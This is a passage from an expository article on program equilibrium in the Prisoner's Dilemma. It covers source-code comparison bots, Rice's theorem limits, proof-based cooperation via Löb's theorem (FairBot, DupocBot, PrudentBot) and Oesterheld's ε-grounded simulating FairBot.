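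| Compiled code | Some simplifications, such as `1000` for `2 * 500` | A different method, or another language |

Even removing comments takes some care, because a `#` inside a string does not begin one. Suppose that A's successor ends with the first of these lines and an opponent replaces it with the second:

```
note = "#1 fan"
note = "#1 fan"; move = "defect"
```

A crude routine that deletes everything after `#` reduces both lines to `note = "`. The successor then mistakes the opponent for a copy and cooperates, while the opponent defects and gets 3. A routine that removed Python's indentation would allow similar exploits.

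Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove a general result about such openings for games in which each program learns only partial information about the other. If both players can always change what their program does without changing what the opponent sees, the only outcomes they can sustain without randomising over programs are those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

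Quining adds a complication. Suppose that A, Updated and Outdated all remove formatting correctly before comparing texts. The comment in Outdated disappears, so it now cooperates with A and with its own copies. Updated still defects against A and Outdated, because its stored copy contains the characters `# hi` inside a string, and N has to leave strings alone. Adding the comment to the stored copy used to let Updated recognize its own copies, but now it makes Updated differ from the other two programs. Programmers who use such a routine should therefore keep comments out of the stored copy, or have the game supply each program's text.

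A syntax tree represents a program as nested operations. `a + (b * c)` and `a + b * c` have the same tree, with the multiplication below the addition. Renaming `a` still changes the tree, so N can replace the names with `v1`, `v2` and so on, in order of appearance. It has to leave some names unchanged, such as those of Python's built-in functions, and renaming may break a program that looks up its own variables by name.

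Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, used similar steps to test instead whether language models can follow a program's logic without help from its names and comments. They removed the comments from 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, used the syntax trees to replace the class names, and then replaced all the names with meaningless strings.

Similarity between syntax trees is a poor guide to behaviour, so accepting any tree that is nearly the same is not a reliable way to cover more edits. Duclaux and colleagues measure this similarity by counting the edits needed to turn one tree into another and adjusting for size. Replacing "cooperate" with "defect" in A changes only one item in the tree but makes the program defect against everyone, while a harmless reorganisation may change dozens of items.

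Compilers translate programs into simpler instructions and often optimize them. Python's compiler, for example, replaces `2 * 500` with `1000`, so two programs with different syntax trees can produce the same instructions. However, the result depends on the compiler and its version. Python's compiled code also records line numbers and variable names, so a program that compares all of it may still treat a copy with an extra blank line as different.

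The players no longer need the same formatting, but they still need the same N, because its code is part of each program's text. If two programmers each write their own routine for removing comments, their programs differ by more than comments and defect against each other. A CliqueBot without such a routine also defects against one that has it.

### Comparing a part, or keeping a list

Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that each program uses to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that the rest of the two programs could differ completely. He compared the shared subroutine to a gene and contrasted it with the green-beard effect in biology, in which a gene gives its carriers both a visible label and a tendency to help others with that label. Mutants can carry the label without helping. Howard's programs avoid this problem because the gene itself is the label.

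That holds only if the opponent uses the subroutine. A program could include it, never run it, and defect. The recogniser therefore has to check what the surrounding code does, as well as the subroutine.

A program could instead carry a list of source texts it will cooperate with. Barasz and colleagues note that the program's author would have to list only programs that cooperate back. This excludes an old CliqueBot, which would defect because the program with the list is not its exact copy. They also object that the author has to do the reasoning, when the program should be able to work out for itself whether an opponent is worth cooperating with.

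### Why no program can always recognise its equals

The ideal N would give the same result for two programs exactly when they behave the same way. Rice's theorem rules this out, because no algorithm can always tell whether a program behaves exactly as a given one does.

A self-referring program shows why. Suppose there were a routine `same(x)` that always finishes and correctly reports whether the program x makes the same move as A against every opponent. By Kleene's recursion theorem, we can write a program that applies the routine to its own text:

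```
if same(me):
    move = "defect"
else:
    move = A(opponent)
```

Suppose a routine called `same` could always determine correctly whether a program behaves like A. Someone could then write a program that runs `same` on itself and contradicts the answer. If `same` reports that the program behaves like A, the program defects against everyone, which differs from A because A cooperates with itself. If `same` reports that it does not, the program does exactly what A would do. The report is false either way, so `same` cannot exist. The same argument applies to any other property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, because a program can check itself for the property and then behave like a program for which the answer would be wrong.

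The trouble arises even with programs that always finish. The program above, for example, always returns a move if `same` always finishes. Limiting the length and running time of programs makes the question decidable in principle, because one could try every possible opponent. But with 95 printable characters, there are about 10^1978 texts of 1,000 characters, which is too many to try.

A recogniser can still be right about every program it accepts if it rejects some programs that behave in the same way. Nakayama describes a family of such recognisers. Two programs are kin if they descend from a common ancestor through harmless edits, such as adding redundant instructions, and an algorithm can check this. The recursion theorem then provides a program that cooperates only with its kin. Nakayama calls this a logically maximal extension of Howard's program. That can't mean that no recogniser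 accepts more programs, since one can always add another harmless edit to the list of those allowed.

He also proves that every such recogniser leaves some program in Outdated's position. An algorithm can decide which programs the recogniser accepts, but by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide which programs behave as the recogniser does. The two sets therefore differ, and the recogniser fails to accept at least one program that behaves the same way. That program cooperates with the recogniser, but the recogniser defects against it. Better normalisation makes such cases rarer but cannot eliminate them.

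Cooper and colleagues face a similar obstacle in a different design, where a program must determine whether an opponent's move depends on private random numbers. By Rice's theorem, it can't do this in every case, so it checks whether the opponent reads those numbers at all. A computer can carry out this check, but it is stricter than necessary, since a program may read a number and ignore it. CliqueBot's test is also too strict. A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma only has to establish that the opponent will cooperate now, not that it would behave like the player against everyone. A program can sometimes prove that an opponent will cooperate even when the opponent's text is very different from its own.

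## Programs that cooperate when they can prove the other will

Since a program in the game receives its opponent's text, it can look for a proof that the opponent will cooperate. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", works this way:

```
def dupoc(me, opponent):
    claim = plays(opponent, me, "cooperate")
    if proof_search(claim, k):
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
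```

Here `me` is the program's own text, which it gets by quining or from the game. The function `plays` writes out the claim that the opponent cooperates when it receives `me`. The function `proof_search` checks whether any string of up to k characters is a valid proof of that claim, where k is the program's budget. Barasz and colleagues study a version with no limit on proof length, which they call FairBot.

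DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof, within its length budget, that its opponent will cooperate too. Nobody can exploit it if its proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. If the opponent always defects, a sound system contains no proof that it cooperates, so DupocBot defects. If the opponent always cooperates, a fairly short proof exists, and DupocBot cooperates if its budget is large enough. With a budget of ten characters, it would defect because no proof fits.

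### Why most people expect two DupocBots to defect

Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what DupocBot does against a copy of itself. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% guessed that the program's proof search would run out and it would defect.

Most of them expected both searches to fail because they imagined an endless chain. To prove that program 2 cooperates, program 1 would have to prove that program 2 finds a proof that program 1 cooperates, which would require proving that program 1 finds a proof that program 2 cooperates, and so on. No finite proof could contain the whole chain.

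The programs are deterministic and always finish, so only one outcome can be right. Yet both cooperation and defection look consistent, since there may be a proof to find if the programs cooperate and none if they defect. Defection seems the natural guess, because a program defects when its search finds no proof.

Both lines of thought take for granted that no short proof exists. For large enough budgets, one does.

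### Löb's theorem

The proof relies on a result that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any proof system that includes Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers. Such a system can make statements about programs and proofs by encoding them as numbers. Write □P for the statement "P has a proof in this system". Löb's theorem is:

If the system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

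In a sound system, □P → P is true for every P, but by Löb's theorem the system can prove it only when it can prove P. If P is a contradiction, □P → P means that the system is consistent. So a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Now take two DupocBots with no limit on proof length. Let A be the statement "program 1 cooperates with program 2" and B the statement "program 2 cooperates with program 1". Barasz and colleagues treat the programs as separate implementations and never use the fact that they make the same move:

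| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □A → B | Program 2 cooperates if it finds a proof that program 1 does |
| 2 | □B → A | Program 1 cooperates if it finds a proof that program 2 does |
| 3 | (□A and □B) → (A and B) | Lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | □(A and B) → (□A and □B) | From a proof of both statements one can derive each |
| 5 | □(A and B) → (A and B) | Lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | A and B | Line 5 and Löb's theorem |

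The proof system can carry out all six lines, so both programs find a proof and cooperate.

Only lines 1 and 2 depend on what the programs do. Establishing them means reading each program's text and confirming that it searches for the right proof and cooperates if it finds it. This takes more work if the programs use different variable names or languages, but lines 3 to 6 stay the same. Comments appear in the proof because A and B are statements about two exact texts. But the texts only identify the programs, and no line requires the two texts to match.

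### How the proof avoids the endless chain

Löb's theorem has a short proof. Let C be the statement that both programs cooperate, and suppose the system proves □C → C, as in line 5.

1. Construct a sentence Ψ that means "if this sentence has a proof, then C". In symbols, Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → C). A sentence can refer to itself by the same trick that lets a quine contain its own text.
2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove □Ψ. From Ψ and □Ψ it derives C. Therefore □Ψ → □C.
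3. Combining this with □C → C gives □Ψ → C.
4. But □Ψ → C is exactly what Ψ means, so steps 1 to 3 prove Ψ.
5. Since Ψ has a proof, □Ψ holds, and step 3 gives C.

As Critch and colleagues explain, the second step relies only on the agents' ability to find proofs, not on any other part of their strategies. The strategies matter in the third step, because verifying cooperation makes the programs cooperate. The argument uses one self-referring sentence instead of the endless chain.

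The same argument can produce mutual defection. CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", searches for a proof that its opponent will defect, and cooperates if it finds none. It never defects against an opponent that cooperates. But when two CupodBots play each other, a proof that both defect would make both defect. With large budgets they find such a proof and get 1 each, while two DupocBots get 2 each, even though CupodBot seems more generous.

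### A DupocBot with an outdated copy of itself

Suppose someone adds a short comment to a DupocBot that gets its text by quining. If they also update the stored copy, the program looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates with its new text. The six lines work as before, and the edited program cooperates with the original.

If someone edits the program but forgets to update its stored copy of its source, the edited program, O, treats the text of the original, D, as its own. O therefore cooperates with an opponent if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with D. D cooperates with its own copies, so O can prove this about D and cooperates with it. D can prove by the same reasoning that O will cooperate, so D cooperates too. Two copies of O also cooperate, because each can prove that the other cooperates with D. After the same mistake, a CliqueBot, which compares exact texts, scored 0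 against the original.

But O can now be exploited. Suppose an opponent cooperates only with D's exact text. O proves that this opponent cooperates with D, so O cooperates, but the opponent defects because O's comment makes its text different from D's. Barasz and colleagues describe a program with the same weakness, JustBot, which cooperates with any program it can prove cooperates with FairBot. JustBot refers to FairBot through a fixed copy of its text, whereas FairBot uses a quine to refer to itself.

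### Slepnev's version and the set Coop(N)

Barasz and colleagues credit Vladimir Slepnev with first proving that FairBot cooperates with itself. Slepnev described an earlier design in *AI cooperation in practice*, under the user name Cousin it. In that design, each program searches for a proof that both programs return the same move, and cooperates if it finds one.

Let S be the statement that both programs make the same move. If both programs find a proof of S, both cooperate, which makes S true. So □S → S, and Löb's theorem gives S. The version on the page also accounts for proof length, using twelve steps and increasing length limits, because a proof that a short proof exists is somewhat longer than the short proof itself.

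Slepnev's program sensibly defects against a program that always defects. It does so because it cannot find a proof within its budget that the two moves are the same, even though they are. If it found one, it would cooperate and the moves would differ.

Slepnev later used this design to define a whole set of programs that cooperate with each other. Let T be a sound formal theory that includes Peano arithmetic, and let F(N) be a suitable function of the number N. A program A belongs to Coop(N) if it meets two conditions:

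1. For any program B, if A cooperates with B, then B cooperates with A.
2. T can prove, in at most N symbols, that A cooperates with any program B for which T proves in at most F(N) symbols that A and B return the same move.

The first condition makes A unexploitable. The second requires that A respond to a certain kind of proof, and that this be reasonably easy to verify from A's text. For any two members, the two short proofs together give the premise of a length-limited version of Löb's theorem, so T proves that both cooperate. The two members also form a program equilibrium, since a player could gain only by defecting against a cooperator, and the first condition rules that out.

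No program in Coop(N) compares texts, and the set can include programs with different styles, different comments, slightly larger budgets or stronger theories. An edit can still remove a program from the set. O fails the first condition because some opponent can exploit it. A long comment might violate the second by pushing the proof about A past N symbols. A reader of Slepnev's draft pointed out that how proofs grow with a program's length depends on how they are written in the theory, and Slepnev agreed that he needed an explicit assumption about this.

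### Modal agents

With no limit on proof length, the result becomes cleaner. Barasz and colleagues define a modal agent as a program whose move depends only on which statements of a certain kind have proofs. The statements concern what the opponent does against the agent itself and against a fixed list of simpler modal agents. FairBot (FB) has one of the simplest definitions. For any opponent X:

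FB cooperates with X ↔ □(X cooperates with FB)

Two programs are behaviourally equivalent if Peano arithmetic proves that both make the same move against every opponent. A modal agent provably makes the same move against behaviourally equivalent opponents. When two modal agents meet, their moves depend only on their defining formulas, so editing a program's text without changing its formula cannot change the outcome. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it defects against programs that are equivalent to it but have different text.

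This also limits the harm to JustBot. It is behaviourally equivalent to FairBot, so no modal agent can treat the two differently, and none can exploit it. Only an opponent that reacts to the text of the source code can exploit JustBot.

The theorem comes close to the desired invariance, but only for programs that no computer could run. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues describe agents that use an oracle to determine which statements have proofs. They regard this as a simplification and expect all their results to hold for limited proof searches. Critch and colleagues were less sure that existing logic was enough to construct a version of every modal agent that uses a limited search.

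### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could defect and get 3 instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues argue against seeing this as a virtue, because many situations can be described as a Prisoner's Dilemma against an unconditional cooperator. In their example, someone with a cold considers going out, and the virus "cooperates" by not mutating into a more dangerous form. Cooperating in return would mean going out and infecting friends, which nobody feels obliged to do.

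Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates with an opponent X only if it can prove that X cooperates with PrudentBot and that X defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects. Unconditional cooperators fail the second test. These are the payoffs to the program on the left:

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
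| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot needs a stronger proof system for its second test. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that FairBot defects therefore requires proving that Peano arithmetic contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Peano arithmetic cannot prove this, since that would amount to proving its own consistency. PrudentBot instead runs the second test in PA+1, which is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If it used Peano arithmetic for both tests, it would no longer cooperate with itself.

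Barasz and colleagues prove that any modal agent that considers only the opponent's move against itself, and provably cooperates with FairBot, also cooperates with unconditional cooperators. An agent that provably cooperates with FairBot but defects against unconditional cooperators must therefore also consider how its opponent plays against some third program.

### Which proof systems work together

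Unlike two CliqueBots, two FairBots written in different languages cooperate, and they can use different proof systems. According to Barasz and colleagues, it is enough that both systems can prove everything some common system can, provided that the common system is strong enough for the Löb argument and can verify this about both systems.

A FairBot can cooperate with another even when their proof systems contradict each other. For example, a FairBot that uses Peano arithmetic (PA) plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent still cooperates with one that uses PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent.

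But that FairBot's proof system is unsound, so opponents can exploit it. Suppose an opponent cooperates only if Peano arithmetic contains a contradiction. FairBot's false axiom lets it "prove" that this opponent cooperates, so FairBot cooperates while the opponent defects. The choice of proof system therefore still matters, even if cooperation can tolerate different ones. A single error in a proof checker could have the same effect as the false axiom.

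*Comparing Payor & Löb* warns that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is very sensitive to the strength of the participants' proof systems. For example, PrudentBot stops cooperating with its own copies if one of its tests uses Peano arithmetic instead of PA+1. Cooperation between two FairBots is less sensitive because neither has to prove that a proof search fails.

Programs can also cooperate without Löb's theorem, and *some constructions for proof based cooperation without loeb* presents five ways to do so. In one, program 1 cooperates exactly when it can prove "if I cooperate, program 2 cooperates", and program 2 cooperates if it can prove that program 1 does. If program 1 cooperates, it has found its proof, and program 2 can verify this and so cooperates. This reasoning proves the conditional that program 1 needs, so both cooperate. The weakness is that program 2 must be able to rule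 out program 1 cooperating for some other reason that program 2 cannot verify.

### Proofs of limited length

A program that has to finish must limit its search for proofs, but Löb's theorem as stated doesn't account for proof length. Critch (2016) proved a version that does, later published in a journal as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch 2019).

Write □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most k characters", and let p[k] be a statement about the number k. In the simplest case, Critch's theorem is:

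If the system proves that □ₖp[k] → p[k] for all large enough k, then it proves p[k] for all large enough k.

For two DupocBots, p[k] is the statement that they cooperate when both have budget k. If p[k] has a proof of at most k characters, both programs find it and cooperate. This meets the condition, so the system proves that they cooperate for every budget above some threshold.

The programs also have to find a proof within their budgets. The theorem yields one general proof, of fixed length, that covers every large budget k. Applying it to a particular budget only requires writing k a few times, which takes about log k characters each time. A budget of one billion, for example, has ten digits. The proof therefore grows much more slowly than the budget and fits within every budget above a certain size, though the theorem doesn't give that size.

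Critch also shows that the two programs need not be DupocBots. He gives each agent a base budget k and adds an allowance G(n) for an opponent whose text has n characters, where G is an increasing function. An agent is G-fair if the proof system can verify the following rule about it:

If "the opponent cooperates with me" has a proof of at most k + G(n) characters, the agent cooperates.

Any two G-fair agents cooperate with each other, provided that G grows fast enough to allow for reasoning about long texts and that both base budgets are large enough. An agent can be G-fair whatever method it uses to find proofs and however its own source code is written. G-fairness never requires an agent to defect, so a program that always cooperates is G-fair too.

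### A comment that is too long for the budget

The allowance for the opponent's length is necessary because a proof about a program has to identify that program. In the proof system of Duclaux and colleagues, for example, a proof is at least as long as the statement it proves. Critch's system allows abbreviations, so a proof that mentions a long text several times has to write it out only once, or not at all if the text has a shorter description, as a comment of a million identical letters does. A comment of a million random letters almost certainly has no shorter description, so the proof would have to include it in full.

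Here is an example with invented figures. Two DupocBots are each 2,000 characters long and have a fixed proof budget of 1,000,000 characters. The shortest proof that they cooperate takes 400,000 characters, which is within the budget, so they cooperate. Someone then adds a comment of 1,000,000 random characters to one program, now called Long, and leaves the other, Short, unchanged.

Short looks for a proof that Long cooperates with Short. The claim contains Long's text, which has 1,002,000 characters, so no proof fits the budget and Short defects. If Long knows its current text, it looks for a proof that Short cooperates with Long, but that claim also exceeds the budget, so Long defects. Long now defects against everyone, even unconditional cooperators, because every claim it tries to prove contains its own text.

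The result is worse if Long quines and its stored copy is out of date. Long then looks for a proof that Short cooperates with the old text, which is Short's own text. This is the original 400,000-character proof, so Long finds it and cooperates. Short still can't fit a proof about Long into its budget, and defects. In the table, Short's payoff comes first:

| Comment added to Long | Long knows its current text | Long has an outdated copy |
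|---|---|---|
| 10 characters | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| 1,000,000 random characters | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

Budgets that grow with the opponent's text can fix this only if Long's author helps. Suppose that each added character lengthens the proof by five characters, to about 5,400,000, and that both programs add ten characters to their budget for each character of the opponent's text. Short's budget against Long is now 1,000,000 + 10 × 1,002,000 = 11,020,000, which is more than enough. But Short is a small program, so Long's budget against Short is only 1,000,000 + 10 × 2,000 = 1,020,000. The claim Long has to prove still includes Long's own comment, so the proof exceeds its budget and Long defects. Short then defects too, because it can't prove the false claim that Long cooperates.

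If Long's author raises the program's base budget to 6,000,000, both proofs fit and the programs cooperate again. The "large enough" base budgets that Critch's theorem requires must therefore also allow for the length of the agent's own text.

Short could also remove comments from Long's text before searching, because they don't affect what Long does. But Long can't remove the comment from its own text in the claim, because the opponent receives the text with the comment and might react to it. Removing comments also doesn't help with a long string that a program stores and never uses.

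A DupocBot with a fixed budget tolerates short comments, but a long enough comment will exceed any fixed budget. Other edits can use up the budget without adding much text. Critch and colleagues note that DupocBot doesn't reward an opponent whose tangled code it can't analyse, even if that opponent would cooperate. They consider this a useful incentive to write programs that others can understand. But a programmer can also lose cooperation by rewriting a clear program as an obscure one with the same behaviour.

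### The cost of searching

The DupocBot above is far too slow to be practical, because the number of strings it has to try grows exponentially with the length of the proof, and the proof in the example has 400,000 characters.

The theorem doesn't depend on the order in which the programs try the strings, though. Critch and colleagues point out that two DupocBots would finish in a fraction of a second if both tried the right proof first. More realistically, the programs could use the search methods of proof assistants, software that helps people write and check proofs. In 2022, Critch and colleagues conjectured that two DupocBots built this way could run and cooperate on an ordinary computer. They also asked how much the two implementations could differ, because a search designed for a particular kind of opponent is faster but less flexible.

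Alternatively, each program could give its opponent a proof along with its text, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one. When someone proposed such a scheme to Slepnev, he suspected that differently written versions would fail to cooperate. The proposer agreed that it worked only for programs with similar enough texts, so it has a problem like CliqueBot's.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

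Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates, but they couldn't prove it. Each program looks like the other with the two moves exchanged, but their proof checkers don't exchange the moves. A proof about one program therefore might have no counterpart of the same length about the other.

In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues settled the question for a proof system they call S. It consists of Peano arithmetic, two symbols for the moves, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is its number of symbols. Swapping the two move symbols throughout a proof in S gives another valid proof of the same length.

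Suppose both programs have budget k. DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it, and CupodBot looks for a proof that DupocBot defects against it. Swapping the moves turns each claim into the other, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had proved that it would cooperate. A sound proof system can't prove a false claim, so both searches fail. DupocBot then defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0. This holds for every budget.

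The argument requires the programs to be exact mirror images, so it doesn't cover a restructured CupodBot. Comments can't affect the argument, because programs in this formal system are abstract expressions without formatting.

Duclaux and colleagues wrote the system and their results in Lean 4, a proof assistant, which checks every proof. Language-model agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines. Duclaux and colleagues also remove Critch's assumption that a system can verify one of its own proofs in a number of characters proportional to the length of that proof. They prove a weaker polynomial bound for S and show that it is enough for the length-limited version of Löb's theorem.

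### When a program has to prove that a search failed

Twelve programs form 78 pairings, counting each program against its own copy. The Lean development decides 69 of them. The other nine depend on whether a program can prove, within its own budget, that another program's search with the same budget finds nothing.

When a search for a proof fails, there isn't always a proof of that failure within the same budget. For example, a program could search for a proof that it will defect, cooperate if it finds one, and defect otherwise. Finding a proof would make the proved statement false, so in a sound system the search fails and the program defects. If there were a proof of this failure within the same budget, the program could use it to prove that it defects, and the search would have succeeded, which is a contradiction.

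CupodTrollBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent is literally CupodBot. It finds no such proof for DupocBot, so it cooperates. DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove that this search fails. If that proof fits DupocBot's budget, both cooperate. If not, DupocBot defects and gets a payoff of 3, while CupodTrollBot gets 0.

Duclaux and colleagues connect these cases to an open question about consistency. For any number n, S can prove that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction, because there are only finitely many proofs to check. But nobody knows whether S has such a consistency proof that is only about n symbols long. If DupocBot's proof about CupodTrollBot fits its budget for large k, then a consistency proof of about that length exists.

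Once PrudentBot has a budget, its behavior depends on the same question. The unlimited version could use PA+1 to prove that FairBot's search fails, but the limited version must find a proof of failure in S. Duclaux and colleagues define a PrudentBot that uses the same budget for both tests. With a large budget, it defects against unconditional cooperators, as intended. It cooperates with DupocBot and with copies of itself if the proofs of failure it needs fit within the budget, and otherwise defects against both.

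## Programs that simulate each other

Instead of proving something about its opponent, a program can simply run it and copy its move:

```
def naive(me, opponent):
    return run(opponent, me)
```

Here `run(opponent, me)` runs the opponent's program, gives it `me` as the text of the player it faces, and returns its move. This works if only one player does it, because anyone who expects to face this program does best to submit one that cooperates. But if two copies meet, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, so neither ever halts. DupocBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates, uses Löb's theorem to avoid a similar endless chain, but a simulator has to run every simulation in the chain.

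### ε-grounded FairBot

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, breaks the chain with a random number. His program is called ε-grounded FairBot, shortened to FairBot in the rest of this section:

```
def fairbot(me, opponent):
    if random() < epsilon:
        return "cooperate"
    return run(opponent, me)
```

`random()` returns a new number between 0 and 1 on each call. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent and copies its move.

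Suppose that ε is 0.1 and two copies play each other:

1. Copy 1 draws 0.62. This is not below 0.1, so it runs copy 2.
2. The simulated copy 2 draws 0.35, so it runs copy 1.
3. This simulated copy 1 draws 0.04 and cooperates.
4. The simulated copy 2 copies that move, and so does the real copy 1.

The real copy 2 runs its own chain with different random numbers. That chain may be longer or shorter, but it also ends in cooperation, because cooperating is the only way any program in it can stop.

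The chance that a chain contains at least n simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿ. This shrinks towards zero as n grows, so both copies halt with probability 1. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 if ε is 0.1 and 99 if ε is 0.01.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The ε case corresponds to the first round, and each simulation corresponds to looking back one round. Other strategies that react only to the opponent's last move can be turned into programs in the same way.

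### Why cooperating is a best reply

Suppose an opponent cooperates with FairBot with probability p. The simulated opponent receives the same text as the real one, so it also cooperates with probability p. FairBot therefore cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 0 to 3, a player gets 1, plus 2 if the other player cooperates, minus 1 if the player itself cooperates. The opponent's average payoff is

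1 + 2(ε + (1 − ε)p) − p = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p

If ε is below 1/2, the opponent's payoff rises with p, so the opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns 2. If ε is exactly 1/2, every value of p earns 2, and if ε is larger, defecting is better. Two FairBots therefore form a program equilibrium as long as ε is at most 1/2 for both. This limit depends on the payoffs. Oesterheld's 2022 note uses a version with a larger reward for mutual cooperation, where the limit is 2/3.

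An opponent that always defects still earns 1 + 2ε, while FairBot earns 1 − ε. When ε is 0.05, they earn 1.1 and 0.95. A smaller ε reduces FairBot's loss but makes the chains longer.

In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Daniel Filan objects that long chains are wasteful because two copies go back and forth without gaining any information. Oesterheld replies that a clever compiler could detect the pattern and work out the result directly. This shortcut might miss an edited FairBot, but the program could then run the chain as usual, so the two would still cooperate, only more slowly.

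### Edits that make no difference

FairBot uses its opponent's text only to run it. Adding a comment, renaming a variable or correctly translating the program into another language that `run` can handle doesn't change the move that comes back. The programmer doesn't need to list harmless edits in advance, as they would for a CliqueBot that simplifies texts before comparing them. FairBot needs only the opponent's move in one situation and never has to decide whether two programs always behave alike, so Rice's theorem isn't an obstacle.

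Two FairBots can also differ in text and in their values of ε. Oesterheld's result requires only one of the two values to be above zero, so FairBot also cooperates with the naive simulator, whose ε is zero. Every second program in their chain of simulations is a FairBot, which can end the chain.

All this assumes that the simulated opponent receives the same input as the real one. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, describes a program that violates this assumption by testing its opponent against a program that always cooperates. The opponent can detect which program it faces, so it can cheat by cooperating in the test and defecting in the real game.

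A quining FairBot with an outdated copy of its own text behaves like a DupocBot in that position. It still cooperates with the original and with its own copies, but an opponent that cooperates only with the old text can exploit it. The FairBot cooperates because the simulated opponent receives the old text and cooperates, but the real opponent receives the new text and defects.

### Opponents that read the text

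CliqueBot, which cooperates only with its exact copy, defects against FairBot. FairBot cooperates if its random number is below ε. Otherwise it runs CliqueBot, sees that it defects, and defects too. CliqueBot therefore earns 1 + 2ε and FairBot 1 − ε, just as if CliqueBot always defected. Removing comments or renaming variables in FairBot would not make CliqueBot cooperate, because the two programs do different things.

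Other opponents can make FairBot's own move depend on its formatting, even though FairBot doesn't examine its own text. Suppose an opponent cooperates only with programs whose text has an even number of characters. When a 200-character FairBot simulates this opponent, the opponent cooperates, so FairBot does too. If someone adds a space to FairBot, and the game gives FairBot its current text, the simulated opponent defects and FairBot usually copies that move.

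Cooper and colleagues define simulation-based programs so that they can run the other players' programs only against programs in the game or against other simulation-based programs. Without this restriction, a simulation-based program could run FairBot against a third program that inspects text, and learn about FairBot's text from the resulting move.

### Running time and failure to halt

An edit that doesn't change a program's moves may still slow it down. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which runs its opponent and copies the move, but defects if the run takes more than one second. Suppose ε is 0.05 and each FairBot in the chain takes 10 milliseconds to draw its number and start the next simulation. Ignoring BudgetBot's own running time, 100 draws fit into a second, and BudgetBot defects only if none of them is below 0.05. The chance of that is 0.95¹⁰⁰,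 or about 0.6%. If someone translates FairBot into a language that runs ten times slower, only ten draws fit, and BudgetBot defects about 60% of the time.

A comment adds almost nothing to the running time, so it would rarely matter here. A faulty rewrite can do more damage if it makes the opponent's program loop forever, because FairBot then loops too unless its random number is below ε. FairBot can't check for this beforehand in every case, because no algorithm can always tell whether a program will halt.

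The same post tries to avoid nested simulations by editing the opponent's code. Its program replaces every `opponent(self)` call with "cooperate", then checks whether the edited opponent could still defect. This makes the result depend on the text again, because an author can write `dummy = opponent` and then `dummy(self)` to make the same call under another name, and the replacement misses it. The program also defects against its own copy, because the copy contains no such call to replace and the check gets stuck.

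### Simulating programs and proving programs

Two players might avoid the problem of exact copies and still choose different designs. In his 2022 note, Oesterheld asks whether FairBot cooperates with programs that search for proofs. Besides DupocBot and PrudentBot, he considers CIMCIC, which Critch, Dennis and Russell proposed. It cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". The table shows how FairBot does against various opponents when ε is 0.05:

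| Opponent | FairBot's average payoff | Opponent's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Another FairBot | 2 | 2 |
| DupocBot | 2 | 2 |
| CIMCIC | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot, adjusted for chance | 2 | 2 |
| Original PrudentBot | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| CliqueBot | 0.95 | 1.1 |

CIMCIC has the easiest proof. If CIMCIC cooperates, FairBot also cooperates, either because its random number is below ε or because it copies CIMCIC's move. CIMCIC can prove this from FairBot's code, so CIMCIC cooperates.

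Analyzing DupocBot requires Löb's theorem. Let F be the statement that FairBot cooperates with DupocBot, and D the statement that DupocBot cooperates with FairBot. As before, □F means that F has a proof.

1. □F → D, because DupocBot cooperates if it finds a proof that FairBot does.
2. D → F, because FairBot copies DupocBot's move or cooperates anyway.
3. □F → F, from the first two lines.
4. F, by Löb's theorem.

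DupocBot finds this proof and cooperates, and FairBot cooperates too. This argument, like most of the note, ignores limits on proof length. A DupocBot with a fixed budget might defect if someone added a very long comment to FairBot, and FairBot would usually copy the defection.

PrudentBot tests whether its opponent defects against an unconditional defector. FairBot fails this test because it cooperates with everyone with probability ε. Oesterheld's adjusted PrudentBot only requires defection with probability at least θ, so it cooperates with FairBot if θ is at most 1 − ε. With that adjustment, any two of the four designs cooperate and form an equilibrium, as long as ε is small enough for the given payoffs. CliqueBot does not cooperate with any of the four.

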